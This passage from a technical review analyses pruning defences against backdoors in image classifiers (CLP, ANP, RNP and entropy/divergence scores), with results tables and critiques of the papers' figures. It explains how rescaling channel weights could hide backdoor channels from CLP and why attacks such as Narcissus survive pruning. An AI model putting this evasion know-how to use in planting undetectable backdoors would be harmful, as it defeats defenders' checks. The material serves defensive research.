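| Trojan | 2.06 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Label-consistent | 2.84 | 1.25 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Blended | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Input-aware | 9.88 | 1.09 | 8.70 | 2.31 |
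| WaNet | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.57 | 1.24 |
| SSBA | – | – | 0.42 | 3.02 |
| Average | 2.81 | 0.67 | 1.89 | 1.04 |

These are strong results for a method that uses no data. Only the input-aware attack's success rate stayed well above ordinary error on both datasets. CLP's largest accuracy loss was 3.02 points, for SSBA on Tiny ImageNet.

CLP took 2.87 seconds on a CPU. ANP took 22.08 seconds on a GPU using 500 images, and plain fine-tuning took 12.35 seconds. CLP is fast because it only computes the largest singular value of a few thousand small matrices and never runs the network on an image.

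ANP did worse than CLP in this comparison. Attack success after ANP averaged 18.23% on CIFAR-10, but most of the gap comes from the all-to-all BadNets attack, which still succeeded 86.22% of the time. The average over the other six attacks was 6.9%. On Tiny ImageNet the average was 17.62%, mainly because WaNet still succeeded 86.98% of the time. In Wu and Wang's experiments, ANP reduced the success of the all-to-one BadNets attack to 0.45%, compared with 5.40% here, so the choice of settings or network probably matters too.

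The CIFAR-10 comparison also appears to contain a copying error. It lists the same accuracy and attack success, to two decimal places, for ANP and neural attention distillation (NAD) on all-to-one BadNets, the input-aware attack and WaNet, and six exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. NAD retrains the network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. The error may be in NAD's column, because its seven attack success rates average 3.67% but the stated average is 4.30%, whereas ANP's stated average agrees with its rows. CLP's figures are unaffected, but its lead over either ANP or NAD is less certain.

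### How much poison, and which cut?

Zheng and colleagues also tested CLP with different shares of poisoned training images, but the labels for the 1% and 10% rows in their table are probably swapped. They write that CLP did worst against the label-consistent attack at a poisoning rate of 1%, where attack success after pruning was about 10%. The table instead has 10.04% in the row for 10% poisoning and 2.84% in the row for 1%. The "1%" row also repeats nearly all the figures from the main experiment, which used 10% poisoning. The conference version has the same problem, as well as the repeated figures for ANP and NAD.

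With the labels switched back, the label-consistent attack's success rate after pruning rises from 2.84% at 10% poisoning to 5.96% at 5% and 10.04% at 1%. No other attack shows such a steady trend; all-to-one BadNets, for instance, goes from 1.38% to 6.42% and then down to 2.76%. These results don't clearly support the prediction, drawn from the batch normalisation example, that rarer triggers produce higher scores and are therefore easier to detect.

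The choice of $u$ matters more for some attacks than others. When Zheng and colleagues gradually lowered $u$ on CIFAR-10, attack success usually fell close to zero well before accuracy began to drop, which suggests that backdoor channels are mostly among the first to be pruned. For Blended, any value between 3 and 5 worked about equally well. The label-consistent attack left the smallest range of $u$ that removed the backdoor without reducing accuracy, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that its channels have less unusual scores.

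For some attacks, attack success jumped back to 100% as $u$ approached zero. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to CLP removing nearly all the channels. But at $u=0$ CLP removes only the channels above the layer's mean, so many would normally survive. Losing those channels is still enough to ruin a network, and a ruined network that gives every image the target label has an attack success rate of 100%.

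The best value also depends on the architecture. For a BadNets backdoor in VGG-16, an older network without shortcuts, the best $u$ was about 9, which did not work for the other architectures. Zheng and colleagues recommend a value between 3 and 4 for general use. At $u=9$, CLP can remove at most one in 82 of a layer's channels, by Cantelli's inequality. The first two layers of a VGG-16 have 64 channels each, so CLP can't prune them, and a layer of 512 channels can lose at most six. The backdoor in this network must therefore have depended on a few channels in later layers.

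A defender can't repeat these tests to find a suitable value, because measuring attack success requires the trigger.

The later paper *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* applied CLP to adapters, which are small added modules that connect the image and text parts of a model. It set $u$ to 1, which lowers the threshold enough that CLP can prune up to 50% of a layer. Each output in these modules has a single row of weights. The largest singular value of a single row is its Euclidean length, so CLP becomes a test for large weights.

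### A bound can rank channels wrongly

CLP replaces the channel Lipschitz constant with an upper bound, then drops the earlier layers' contribution to get a norm of the channel's own weights. That contribution is a product shared by all channels in the same layer, so it cancels exactly when they are compared. However, a channel with a larger bound doesn't necessarily have a larger Lipschitz constant.

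Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the first layer multiplies the first pixel by 10 and the second by 0.1. The layer's spectral norm is 10. In the next layer, channel A reads only the second pixel's signal, with weight 3, and channel B reads only the first pixel's, with weight 1. Multiplying each weight by the spectral norm gives bounds of 30 for A and 10 for B. But per unit of change in the image, A can change by at most 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and B by 1 × 10 = 10. The bound therefore makes A look three times as sensitive as B, although B is about 33 times as sensitive as A.

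The error arises because the bound assumes that every channel responds to the direction in which the earlier layers stretch their input the most. Channels in the same layer usually respond to different directions, and CLP could correct for this only by tracking how much the earlier layers stretch each one. That would take more computation and would still be approximate in a deep network.

Xu and colleagues, who developed the detector BAN, raise a related objection. They note that CLP relies on an upper bound, and that Zheng and colleagues don't thoroughly discuss how a channel's constant relates to the whole network's, which is what the theory of Lipschitz continuity is really about. They add that Lipschitz constants estimated from observed data tend to be too high. That point doesn't apply to CLP, which doesn't estimate them from data, although its bound can be far too high for a different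 reason.

The objection about the whole network is more serious, because CLP's score leaves out how strongly later layers use a channel's output. Removing a channel can't increase the spectral norm of its layer's weight matrix, so pruning never worsens the bound for the whole network, but it may not improve it much. The bound also doesn't show which of the removed channels mattered to the backdoor.

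### The same network with different scores

A second problem is that a channel's CLP score can change without changing the network's output. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, dividing a channel's incoming weights and bias by 3 makes its output a third as large, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 3 cancels the change. The network gives exactly the same answer for every image, but the channel's score falls to a third of its original value. Its true Lipschitz constant falls by the same factor, so computing the constant exactly would not solve the problem.

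In the layer with 62 channels of norm 1 and two of norm 3, this adjustment gives all 64 channels a norm of 1. The standard deviation is then zero and CLP removes nothing, while the trigger works as well as before. The larger outgoing weights raise norms in the next layer, so some channels there might stand out, but an attacker could adjust those as well.

Batch normalisation doesn't prevent this. Merging makes the score independent of the size of the raw filter weights, but an attacker can still divide a channel's scale γ and shift β by 3 and multiply the next layer's weights on that channel by 3. In a ResNet-18, the attacker can rescale channels inside a block one at a time, but has to rescale a channel that adds to a shortcut together with all the others that feed the same sum.

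Such rescaling does not change the errors that ANP's perturbation causes, because ANP changes each neuron's parameters by a percentage. If the weights and bias are a third as large, a 40% increase is also a third as large, and the next layer's tripled weights exactly offset the reduction.

The score thus depends on how the network divides the scale of its weights between layers. It can differ between two networks that behave identically on every image, so it can't measure behaviour alone. The trigger-activated change has the same weakness, since it also shrinks to a third in this example. CLP's good results must therefore depend partly on how training sets the scale of each layer.

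### Why backdoor channels might have large weights

One candidate is weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights during training. In a plain network without batch normalisation, a channel with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1/3 has a sum of squares of about 9.11. Rescaling both weights to 1 leaves the function unchanged and reduces the sum to 2. Weight decay therefore favours channels whose incoming and outgoing weights are about the same size. In a network trained this way, a large incoming norm usually comes with large outgoing weights, so the channel also strongly influences the next layer.

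This would make the score more informative than its definition suggests, because it would reflect a channel's influence as well as its sensitivity. Batch normalisation complicates the balance, and rescaling the network removes it. An attacker who supplies a finished network can rescale it after training.

In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) directly studied the link between weight size and backdoors. They trained ResNet-18 networks with six attacks, then measured the norm of each filter's weights and how much removing the filter raised the loss on clean images and on the backdoor task. Most filters that served the backdoor had larger norms than clean filters whose removal raised the loss on clean images just as little.

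Their explanation also starts from weight decay, which shrinks weights that contribute little. A filter's norm should therefore roughly match its contribution to everything the network has learned. A backdoor filter contributes to a task that clean images don't reveal, so its weights look too large for its apparent contribution.

This finding only partly supports CLP, because Li, Jiang and Yi compare filters that matter equally for clean images, while CLP compares all the filters in a layer. Suppose a layer has a clean filter with norm 4 that the network depends on heavily, a backdoor filter with norm 2 that is suspicious because clean images don't need it at all, and many minor filters with norm 0.5. CLP gives the important clean filter a higher score than the backdoor filter and would remove it first. Measuring each filter's importance would avoid that mistake but requires clean images,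 which CLP was designed to do without.

Li, Jiang and Yi also found many filters that contributed to both the backdoor and normal classification. Removing one of these weakens the backdoor but also harms accuracy, so even a perfect ranking of filters could not always separate the two. The link between a filter's norm and the backdoor was clearest in strongly regularised networks and weaker in networks with less regularisation or unfinished training. Some advanced attacks, such as DFST and LIRA, can produce backdoor filters with small norms, which are hard to tell from filters that do nothing.

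Zhu and colleagues provide evidence by changing the weights instead of only measuring them. They started with a CIFAR-10 network that had a Blended backdoor and 97.71% attack success. Fine-tuning it on 5% of the clean training data hardly changed the norms in the last convolutional layer, and attack success was still 82.22%. They also fine-tuned the same network with an added perturbation that allows larger changes to larger weights. This lowered the norms, most of all for the neurons with the highest initial norms, and attack success fell to 4.91%. Across ten attacks, attack success averaged 2.47% with the perturbation and 38.81% without it.

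Their explanation is that neurons with large weights let the trigger's features override the normal ones. The experiment fits this but doesn't prove it, because the modified training changed the whole network, not just the neurons with the largest weights. Shrinking those neurons' incoming weights and enlarging their outgoing weights to match would lower the norms just as much but leave the backdoor intact.

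Li, Jiang and Yi use weight size to explain ANP too. A 40% perturbation adds 1.2 to a norm of 3 but only 0.4 to a norm of 1, so the search can boost large backdoor filters the most. Size can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling a channel changes its norm without changing how ANP's perturbation affects the predictions. But if weight decay keeps incoming and outgoing weights in balance, channels with large norms should often be influential as well, and ANP and CLP should remove many of the same channels. Randomly rescaling a backdoored network's channels and running both methods again would show how much CLP depends on that balance.

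## How many channels are flagged and how many need to go

ANP and CLP both assume that a backdoor depends on a small share of a network's channels. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), Zheng, Tang and colleagues, who also developed CLP, gradually pruned backdoored ResNet-18 networks and recorded how many neurons they had removed when attack success fell below 10%. For some attacks, removing two of the 4,800 channels was enough.

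One paper compares ANP with two scores that it introduces. Both are meant to find neurons whose values follow a different distribution on poisoned images than on clean ones, and neither measures sensitivity.

### The entropy and divergence scores

The entropy score uses a neuron's pre-activation, which here means the largest value in its feature map before the nonlinear function. An ordinary neuron's pre-activations over many images form roughly a bell curve, whether or not some of the images carry the trigger. In a backdoor neuron, the pre-activations from triggered images form a second, separate bump.

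To detect the second bump, the method rescales each neuron's values to a variance of 1 and computes their differential entropy:

$$h=-\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz$$

where $p$ is the density of the values. Among all distributions with variance 1, the bell curve has the highest entropy, about 1.42. Suppose that 10% of the images carry the trigger and that their values lie ten standard deviations from the rest. The entropy is then about 0.59. With 1% of the images poisoned, it is about 1.13, which is closer to that of an ordinary neuron.

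Entropy pruning removes neurons whose entropy is more than $u$ standard deviations below their layer's mean. It needs the poisoned training set, but the defender doesn't have to know which images are poisoned. ANP and CLP work without that data, so entropy pruning has an advantage in the comparison.

The divergence score needs only clean images. Batch normalisation stores each channel's mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ from training, when poisoned images were part of the data. The defender computes the same two numbers, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, on clean images and measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves:

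$$D=\log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2}-\frac12$$

$D$ is zero when the stored and clean statistics agree. If a channel has a clean mean of 0 and variance of 1, and poisoning raises a tenth of its values by ten standard deviations, the stored mean is 1, the stored variance is 10, and $D$ is about 0.75. The method prunes channels whose divergence is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's mean. CLP uses the same rule.

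Both scores work less well when fewer images are poisoned, though the effect varies by attack. With $u$ at 3, lowering the share of poisoned images from 10% to 1% raised Refool's attack success after pruning from 8.90% to 24.08% with the entropy score and from 6.48% to 21.22% with the divergence score. For all-to-one BadNets, attack success after pruning stayed below 3% with either score.

### The fewest neurons for each attack

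Zheng and colleagues varied $u$ for their own scores and the mask threshold for ANP to find the fewest channels they had to remove to bring attack success below 10%. The SSBA network was trained on Tiny ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Entropy | Divergence | ANP | ANP, share of channels | Accuracy before → after ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.08% | 93.86 → 93.60 |
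| BadNets, all-to-all | 7 | 10 | 235 | 4.9% | 94.60 → 80.00 |
| Blended | 2 | 2 | 27 | 0.6% | 94.17 → 93.84 |
| Label-consistent | 19 | 71 | 256 | 5.3% | 94.99 → 91.45 |
| Refool | 79 | 6 | 186 | 3.9% | 94.24 → 63.91 |
| Input-aware | 10 | 6 | 36 | 0.8% | 93.87 → 93.27 |
| WaNet | 43 | 13 | 3 | 0.06% | 94.11 → 94.99 |
| SSBA | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0.1% | 66.51 → 66.49 |

For every attack, at least one of the three methods had to remove no more than 19 neurons, or 0.4% of the network. But no method had the lowest count for every attack. For Refool, pruning by the entropy score meant removing 79 neurons, compared with six for the divergence score. For WaNet, ANP had to remove only three, compared with 13 and 43 for the other two methods. Accuracy on the WaNet network rose by almost a point after ANP removed those three neurons. That gain is surprisingly large, so the before and after figures may come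 from different networks.

On Blended, removing two neurons based on either the entropy or the divergence score gave 94.21% accuracy and 3.40% attack success, so the two scores probably flagged the same neurons.

ANP's high counts reflect its ranking of neurons more than the backdoors themselves. In the paper's main comparison, ANP left the all-to-all BadNets attack with 86.22% success and the network with 90.29% accuracy. Further pruning reduced attack success to 3.44%, but by then ANP had removed 235 neurons and accuracy was 80%. Pruning by the entropy score reduced attack success to 2.00% by removing seven neurons, with accuracy at 94.73%. ANP must therefore have ranked many useful neurons ahead of some that the backdoor depended on. The problem was milder in a network trained by another group, where Li and colleagues used ANP to reduce an all-to-all BadNets attack to 6.16% success with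 88.58% accuracy.

Refool followed a similar pattern. In the main comparison, ANP left 26.96% attack success and 91.71% accuracy. Pruning 186 neurons cut attack success to 1.29%, but it also removed so many useful neurons that accuracy fell to 63.91%. Some of the drop in attack success may reflect general damage to the network rather than a repaired backdoor. Attack success also ended far below the 10% line, so a finer search over thresholds might have stopped after pruning fewer neurons.

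### What ANP removes without knowing the attack success

A defender can't tell when they have pruned just enough neurons to stop the attack, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. ANP instead removes every neuron whose mask is below a fixed threshold. Wu and Wang counted the neurons this removed from a network backdoored with the Blended attack, varying the perturbation budget and the number of steps used to search for a harmful perturbation.

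| Steps | Neurons removed, ε = 0.1 | Attack success, ε = 0.1 | Neurons removed, ε = 0.4 | Attack success, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 233 | 0.46% |
| 2 | 188 | 13.40% | 239 | 1.30% |
| 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 281 | 5.30% |
| 10 | 259 | 0.90% | 296 | 31.34% |

The default setting, one step at a budget of 0.4, removed 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons (4.8%). On the other group's Blended network, only 27 neurons had to be removed with ANP, and only two with the entropy score.

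More steps pruned more neurons at both budgets, but the extra pruning weakened the backdoor only at the smaller budget. At the larger budget, ten steps removed 296 neurons and one step removed 233, yet the backdoor was much stronger after ten steps. The 296 neurons probably didn't include all of the 233, since removing the same neurons and some extra ones would normally not bring a backdoor back. Accuracy was 94.28% with the 296 neurons removed and 93.44% with the 233 removed, so many of the 296 contributed little to classifying clean images.

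The count also varies widely between studies of the same attack. Li and colleagues reported that ANP removed 42 neurons from their Blended network, leaving 0.50% attack success, and 88 from a SIG network. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports much higher counts for SIG, with 328 neurons removed when 5% of the training data was poisoned and 466 when 10% was. In a network the size of a ResNet-18, the SIG counts range from about 2% to almost 10% of the channels.

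The contrast is even larger for BadNets. Wu and Wang had to remove about 5% of the neurons, or 240, before attack success became low, compared with four in the later count. The triggers and poisoning rates differed, but tied masks could be part of the reason. Many of Wu and Wang's masks ended at zero, so the mask values don't rank those neurons. Removing neurons in mask order may therefore take out much of this group before reaching the few that matter. A threshold has a similar problem because it has to remove the whole group at once.

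Removing too many neurons can reduce a network's accuracy. Xu and colleagues ran ANP on networks trained with the BadNets recipe but with no more than ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. These networks lost 2.49 points of accuracy under the benchmark's usual rule, which sets the threshold by attack success, and 6.44 points under a rule that doesn't use attack success.

### Two convolutional neurons or 150 connected ones

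The number of neurons to remove also depends on which layers are pruned. The small MNIST network that Wu and Wang repaired had 48 neurons in its two convolutional layers and 512 in its fully connected layer, where each neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removed two of the 48 neurons, or 4.2%, when applied only to the convolutional layers. When applied only to the fully connected layer, it removed 150 of 512, or 29%, yet attack success stayed higher and accuracy fell further. With all 560 neurons available, ANP removed eight, or 1.4%, leaving 0.32% attack success and 99.22% accuracy.

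A convolutional filter responds to the same small pattern at every position, so one or two filters may be enough to detect a patch. Once their signal reaches the fully connected layer, any of its 512 neurons can use it. This would explain why the backdoor was easier to remove before that layer.

ANP also had to remove many neurons from a network with five fully connected layers and no convolutions. Removing 560 of the 2,000 neurons (28%) reduced attack success from 100% to 1.93% and accuracy from 98.08% to 93.86%. Percentages from convolutional networks therefore don't apply to other kinds of network. Even within one network, the same percentage can mean very different things in different layers.

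### Counts for reconstructive pruning and CLP

Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), which first makes a network unlearn clean images, removed 41 neurons from a BadNets network, or 0.9% of the channels. Across the twelve attacks that Li and colleagues tested, RNP removed from 28 neurons (for Blended) to 155 (for FC), and ANP removed from 42 to 199. On average, RNP removed 76 neurons (1.6% of the channels) and ANP removed 110 (2.3%).

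These aren't minimum counts, because Li and colleagues chose RNP's threshold by how much accuracy had fallen. On the BadNets network, they also recorded attack success at several thresholds:

| Neurons removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 11 | 95.50% | 92.84% |
| 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
| 41 | 0.20% | 92.22% |
| 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

When neurons are removed in the order of this ranking, attack success falls below 10% between the 24th and 41st neuron. Most of the drop happens within those 18 neurons, so a defender who stops slightly early leaves a working backdoor. Accuracy barely changes over the same range, so the defender can't use it to tell when to stop.

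Li and colleagues conclude from their counts that complex attacks, including WaNet, create more backdoor neurons. RNP removed 92 neurons for WaNet, and ANP removed 126. But the minimum number ANP needed to remove was only three for WaNet, compared with four for all-to-one BadNets. A method may remove many neurons only because it had trouble finding the right ones, or because it could remove many others before accuracy fell.

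There are few counts of how many channels CLP removes. In *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, Li, Yu and Yi (2024) compared which neurons several methods removed from the 512-channel last convolutional layer of a backdoored ResNet-18. CLP and RNP each removed 33, or 6.4% of the layer. Fine-pruning, which targets neurons that are inactive on clean images, removed 88. Li, Yu and Yi's method, which uses reinforcement learning to decide what to prune, removed 136.

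They also removed each neuron on its own and measured how the loss changed on clean and on triggered images. None of the 88 neurons that fine-pruning removed appeared to support the backdoor. CLP found some that did, but it also pruned some whose removal harmed only normal classification. RNP missed the neurons with the largest effect on the backdoor. So two methods can remove the same number of neurons and make different mistakes.

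CLP removed 33 of the layer's 512 neurons, which is within the 10% ceiling, or 51 neurons, that applies at $u=3$. Li, Yu and Yi tuned each method for the best result and don't give the value of $u$ for this layer. By the inequality behind the ceiling, a value above 3.8 could not have removed 33 neurons. If $u$ was 3, a normal distribution would have put fewer than one channel above the cut, so the layer had far more large norms than a normal distribution would produce, though not all of them belonged to backdoor channels.

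A count from one layer can't be scaled up to the whole network, because CLP sets a separate threshold for each layer and removes no channels from a layer without outliers. Measuring how many channels CLP has to remove in total would require the same test used for the entropy, divergence and ANP rankings. For CLP, this means lowering $u$ step by step and recording how many channels have been removed when attack success falls below a fixed level.

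### What a minimum count can show

The fewest neurons a method can remove to stop an attack is an upper limit on the size of the smallest set that would suffice. Even if a method has to remove 235 neurons, a much smaller set may exist, as it did for all-to-all BadNets.

The limit can be very loose when the ranking is poor. Liu and colleagues, who developed fine-pruning, removed neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active. In three networks, they had to remove between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons before attack success dropped sharply. The first neurons removed were inactive on both clean and triggered images, so removing them did not affect the backdoor.

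The minimum number of channels that must be removed to disable a backdoor can be smaller than the number that carry it. Suppose that a trigger has to raise the "airplane" score by at least 5 to change the label, and ten channels add 1 each. Removing six channels leaves an increase of only 4, so six removals are enough although all ten channels carry the signal. If instead the signal passes through one channel in an early layer and then one in a later layer, removing either stops it, so the minimum is one although two channels carry the backdoor.

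In the RNP experiments, Li and colleagues pruned one block of the BadNets network at a time. They removed 56, 67, 62 and 55 neurons from the first to the fourth block, and each cut alone brought attack success below 10%. The network therefore had at least four separate sets of neurons whose removal was enough to do this. The cut to the first block removed more than a fifth of its 256 channels, which helps explain why accuracy fell most there.

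The counts also depend on the 10% threshold for attack success, which allows about ten times as many triggered images to receive the target label as ordinary error might produce on CIFAR-10. In 13 of the 24 cases in the minimum count, attack success was still above 5% when pruning stopped. Six of those 13 cases used the divergence score, so a 5% threshold would raise its counts most often. For the label-consistent attack, pruning 71 neurons by divergence score left attack success at 9.67%.

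Zheng and colleagues also give only one count per method and attack, each from a particular trained network, and don't report how the counts vary across repeated training. Small differences, such as two versus three neurons for BadNets, may therefore be due to chance. The gap between seven and 235 for the all-to-all attack is much harder to explain by chance, because it comes with a loss of more than 14 points of accuracy.

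Even with a better ranking, many channels may need to be pruned. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* tested its own attack, Grond, by ranking neurons by trigger-activated change, which requires the trigger, and pruning those with the largest change. The paper reports that this lowered clean accuracy because Grond spreads the backdoor over many neurons instead of a few prominent ones.

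Zheng and colleagues call a neuron a backdoor neuron if removing it alone improves the network's loss on triggered images by more than a threshold τ. The number of backdoor neurons therefore depends on τ, and the definition can miss redundant neurons. If two channels can each trigger the target label without the other, removing one may change the loss very little, so neither might count as a backdoor neuron even though both must be removed to stop the attack.

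## Which attacks survive the pruning

A backdoor that depends on a few channels should be easy to remove once the defender has found them. ANP and CLP look for those channels using two different kinds of sensitivity, but an attack doesn't have to produce either. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* tested ANP, CLP and RNP on networks backdoored with twelve published attacks. Two of the attacks, Narcissus and Adap-Blend, kept about half or more of their success under ANP and nearly all of it under CLP.

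### Twelve attacks on CIFAR-10

The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks with 5% of the training images poisoned. Before repair, every attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. They gave ANP, RNP and ordinary fine-tuning 500 clean images each, and ran the pruning methods with the default settings from each method's published code.

This section adds two attacks, AdvDoor and DFBA. AdvDoor's trigger is a faint pattern computed to push images towards the target class. DFBA plants a backdoor by changing a few weights directly, without training. The table gives the attack success rate after repair, in percent.

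| Attack | Fine-tuning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 43.96 | 1.06 | 49.02 | 13.82 |
| Blended | 99.61 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 57.98 |
| WaNet | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.12 | 3.17 |
| Input-aware | 2.16 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| AdvDoor | 68.68 | 28.83 | 6.13 | 44.60 |
| BppAttack | 3.40 | 2.97 | 1.89 | 5.79 |
| Label-consistent | 88.52 | 24.43 | 0.38 | 33.60 |
| Narcissus | 92.91 | 49.18 | 97.82 | 94.59 |
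| Adap-Blend | 98.73 | 67.73 | 99.62 | 1.56 |
| SSDT | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 3.30 |
| DFST | 2.07 | 3.72 | 3.53 | 12.68 |
| DFBA | 10.10 | 9.55 | 9.57 | 0.90 |
| Average | 42.65 | 15.80 | 22.71 | 22.70 |
| Average accuracy loss (points) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.95 | 3.79 |

The success rates of WaNet, the input-aware attack, BppAttack and SSDT fell below 6% under all three pruning methods. But ordinary fine-tuning brought the same four below 4%, so these results are weak evidence that sensitivity finds backdoors. The six attacks that fine-tuning left above 40% are more informative. ANP almost eliminated BadNets and Blended, and CLP almost eliminated Blended and the label-consistent attack.

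Narcissus is the only attack whose success rate stayed at or above 49% under all three pruning methods (ANP, CLP and RNP). Adap-Blend withstood ANP and CLP, but RNP reduced its success rate to 1.56% while lowering the network's accuracy by 14 points. ANP lowered the same network's accuracy by 6 points, and the network still assigned the target label to two thirds of the triggered images.

CLP lowered the accuracy of the Narcissus and Adap-Blend networks by only 0.39 and 0.25 points. Any channels it removed mattered little to the backdoor or to ordinary images.

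The researchers count an attack as resisting a defence only if its success rate stays above 60%. By that standard, Narcissus failed against ANP, although about half of the triggered images still received the target label. DFBA's scores near 10%, however, may come only from counting images that really belong to the target class.

Some of these figures differ from earlier ones for the same attack and method. After ANP, the label-consistent attack had a success rate of 24.43% here, compared with 3.98% to 15.20% in three earlier experiments. In the RNP paper, Adap-Blend had a success rate of 23.71% after ANP, about a third of the figure in the table. An attack's measured success rate therefore depends on the particular trained network as much as on the attack.

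### The BadNets result

BadNets is the oldest and simplest attack in the test, yet it still had a 49.02% success rate after CLP, compared with 1.38% in CLP's own paper. Both experiments used a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and a 3×3 patch. CLP reduced accuracy by 4.14 points in this test and by 0.40 in the original. Pruning too little can't fully explain the backdoor's survival, because CLP removed channels that the network needed while leaving much of the backdoor in place.

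The original test poisoned 10% of the training data, and the later test poisoned 5%. This difference explains little, since Zheng and colleagues also tried 5% and got 6.42%.

The training schedules are a more plausible cause. Zheng and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it smoothly over 150 epochs, or passes through the training data. The later test started at 0.01 and lowered the rate after 100 and 150 of its 200 epochs. Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step by an amount proportional to the learning rate, so its total pull depends on the sum of the rates. Over the first schedule the rate averages about 0.05, which gives

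$$150 \times 0.05 = 7.5$$

If the second schedule cut the rate tenfold each time, as is usual, its sum is

$$100\times 0.01+50\times 0.001+50\times 0.0001\approx 1.06$$

With the same batch size, momentum and decay strength, weight decay would have shrunk the weights about seven times as fast in the original experiment. CLP needs this shrinkage for large norms to identify channels that do something unusual. Consistent with this, Li, Jiang and Yi found that a filter's norm was less closely linked to the backdoor in networks with less regularisation. But this is an inference from two experiments that differ in several ways. Training the same network at both learning rates and running CLP on each would test it directly.

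Chance may also affect the results, as the test gives only one figure per attack and no spread. In *SoK*, Abad and colleagues ran a BadNets experiment ten times with each of several other defences, using a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most of the defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half.

### Larger images and traffic signs

CLP did much worse on a harder dataset. The researchers picked 200 ImageNet classes at random, with 1,300 training images each, and resized the images to 224×224 pixels. They trained InceptionNeXt-Small, a recent convolutional network with large filters, instead of a ResNet-18. They also trained ResNet-18 networks on 32×32-pixel images from GTSRB, the German traffic-sign set. The table shows attack success in percent and the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

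| Attack | ImageNet subset, before | ImageNet subset, after CLP | Accuracy loss, ImageNet subset | Traffic signs, after CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.03 | 64.86 | 9.91 | 0.47 |
| Blended | 95.63 | 23.38 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| WaNet | 99.97 | 99.78 | 4.06 | 18.14 |
| Input-aware | 99.98 | 84.49 | 2.77 | 14.63 |
| AdvDoor | 100 | 100 | 2.82 | 66.39 |
| BppAttack | 92.74 | 2.34 | 1.26 | 2.29 |
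| Narcissus | 81.28 | 86.37 | 0.74 | 97.60 |
| SSDT | 100 | 94.00 | −0.57 | 19.31 |

On the ImageNet subset, CLP reduced the success rate of only one of the eight attacks, BppAttack, to below 20%. WaNet and the input-aware attack, which were both easy to remove on CIFAR-10, kept most or nearly all of their success. On traffic signs, CLP removed BadNets and Blended almost completely but left Narcissus with a 97.60% success rate.

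The number of classes can't explain the poor results, because Tiny ImageNet also has 200, and CLP's developers reduced WaNet to 1.57% and the input-aware attack to 8.70% on it. Their test used smaller images and a ResNet-18, so the image size, the architecture or the training recipe could be responsible. Large filters are one possible reason, because CLP's score only approximates a filter's true norm and can fall further below it when the filter covers more positions.

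The experiment says nothing about ANP or RNP on large images, because the researchers ran only CLP and two fine-tuning methods on these datasets.

### Do the survivors lack prominent channels?

The researchers explain their results by the trigger-activated change, the average change the trigger causes in a channel's output. They argue, partly from measurement and partly from inference, that pruning works on attacks that produce a few channels with an exceptionally large change, and that an attack without such channels should be hard to remove by pruning.

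Among 512 channels measured near the end of a ResNet-18, some in the backdoored networks had much higher trigger-activated change than any in benign networks. For each of ten attacks, switching off every channel above a threshold kept accuracy high and attack success low when the threshold was tuned for that attack.

That second experiment complicates the explanation, because an attack that can be stopped by pruning a few prominent channels should not survive a method that can find them. The researchers chose the threshold with access to the trigger and the attack success rate, neither of which a defender has. So when ANP or CLP fails, the prominent channels may well exist but lack the kind of sensitivity that the method measures.

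A channel can easily rank high on trigger-activated change but not on CLP's score, or the reverse. Suppose a trigger changes a layer's input by a vector of length 6. A channel whose weights have norm 1 and point exactly along this vector changes by 6. A channel whose weights have norm 3, but only a tenth of that length along the vector, changes by 1.8. The first channel has the larger trigger-activated change, but CLP gives the second a score three times as high.

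The researchers also used a mask like BAN's to separate the features just before the classification layer into those that clean images need and those left over, then measured how badly the leftover features classify clean images. For WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack, the leftover features had a much higher loss than the others, which the researchers take as a sign of prominent backdoor features. The difference was smaller for AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend.

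This division matches the CIFAR-10 results fairly well. All three pruning methods removed the attacks with prominent features, while each of the other three attacks stayed above 40% under at least one method. But the measure depends on the penalty for large masks, and BAN's mask changed abruptly between penalties of 0.7 and 0.8. The researchers used 0.72 for all the attacks, so some of the differences between networks could come from the penalty at which each network's mask changes.

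We can only infer why Narcissus and Adap-Blend leave less prominent features. The Narcissus trigger points into the target class, so it probably acts partly through features that the network uses to recognize real members of that class. Suppose the "bird" score has to rise by 6 and the trigger moves the image by a distance of 3. If ordinary features ignore the trigger, the backdoor has to raise the score by 2 per unit of distance. If ordinary features already raise the score by 4, the backdoor has to add only 2, or about 0.67 per unit. Weaker backdoor channels are then enough, and removing the ordinary features that supply the other 4 would make the network worse at recognizing birds.

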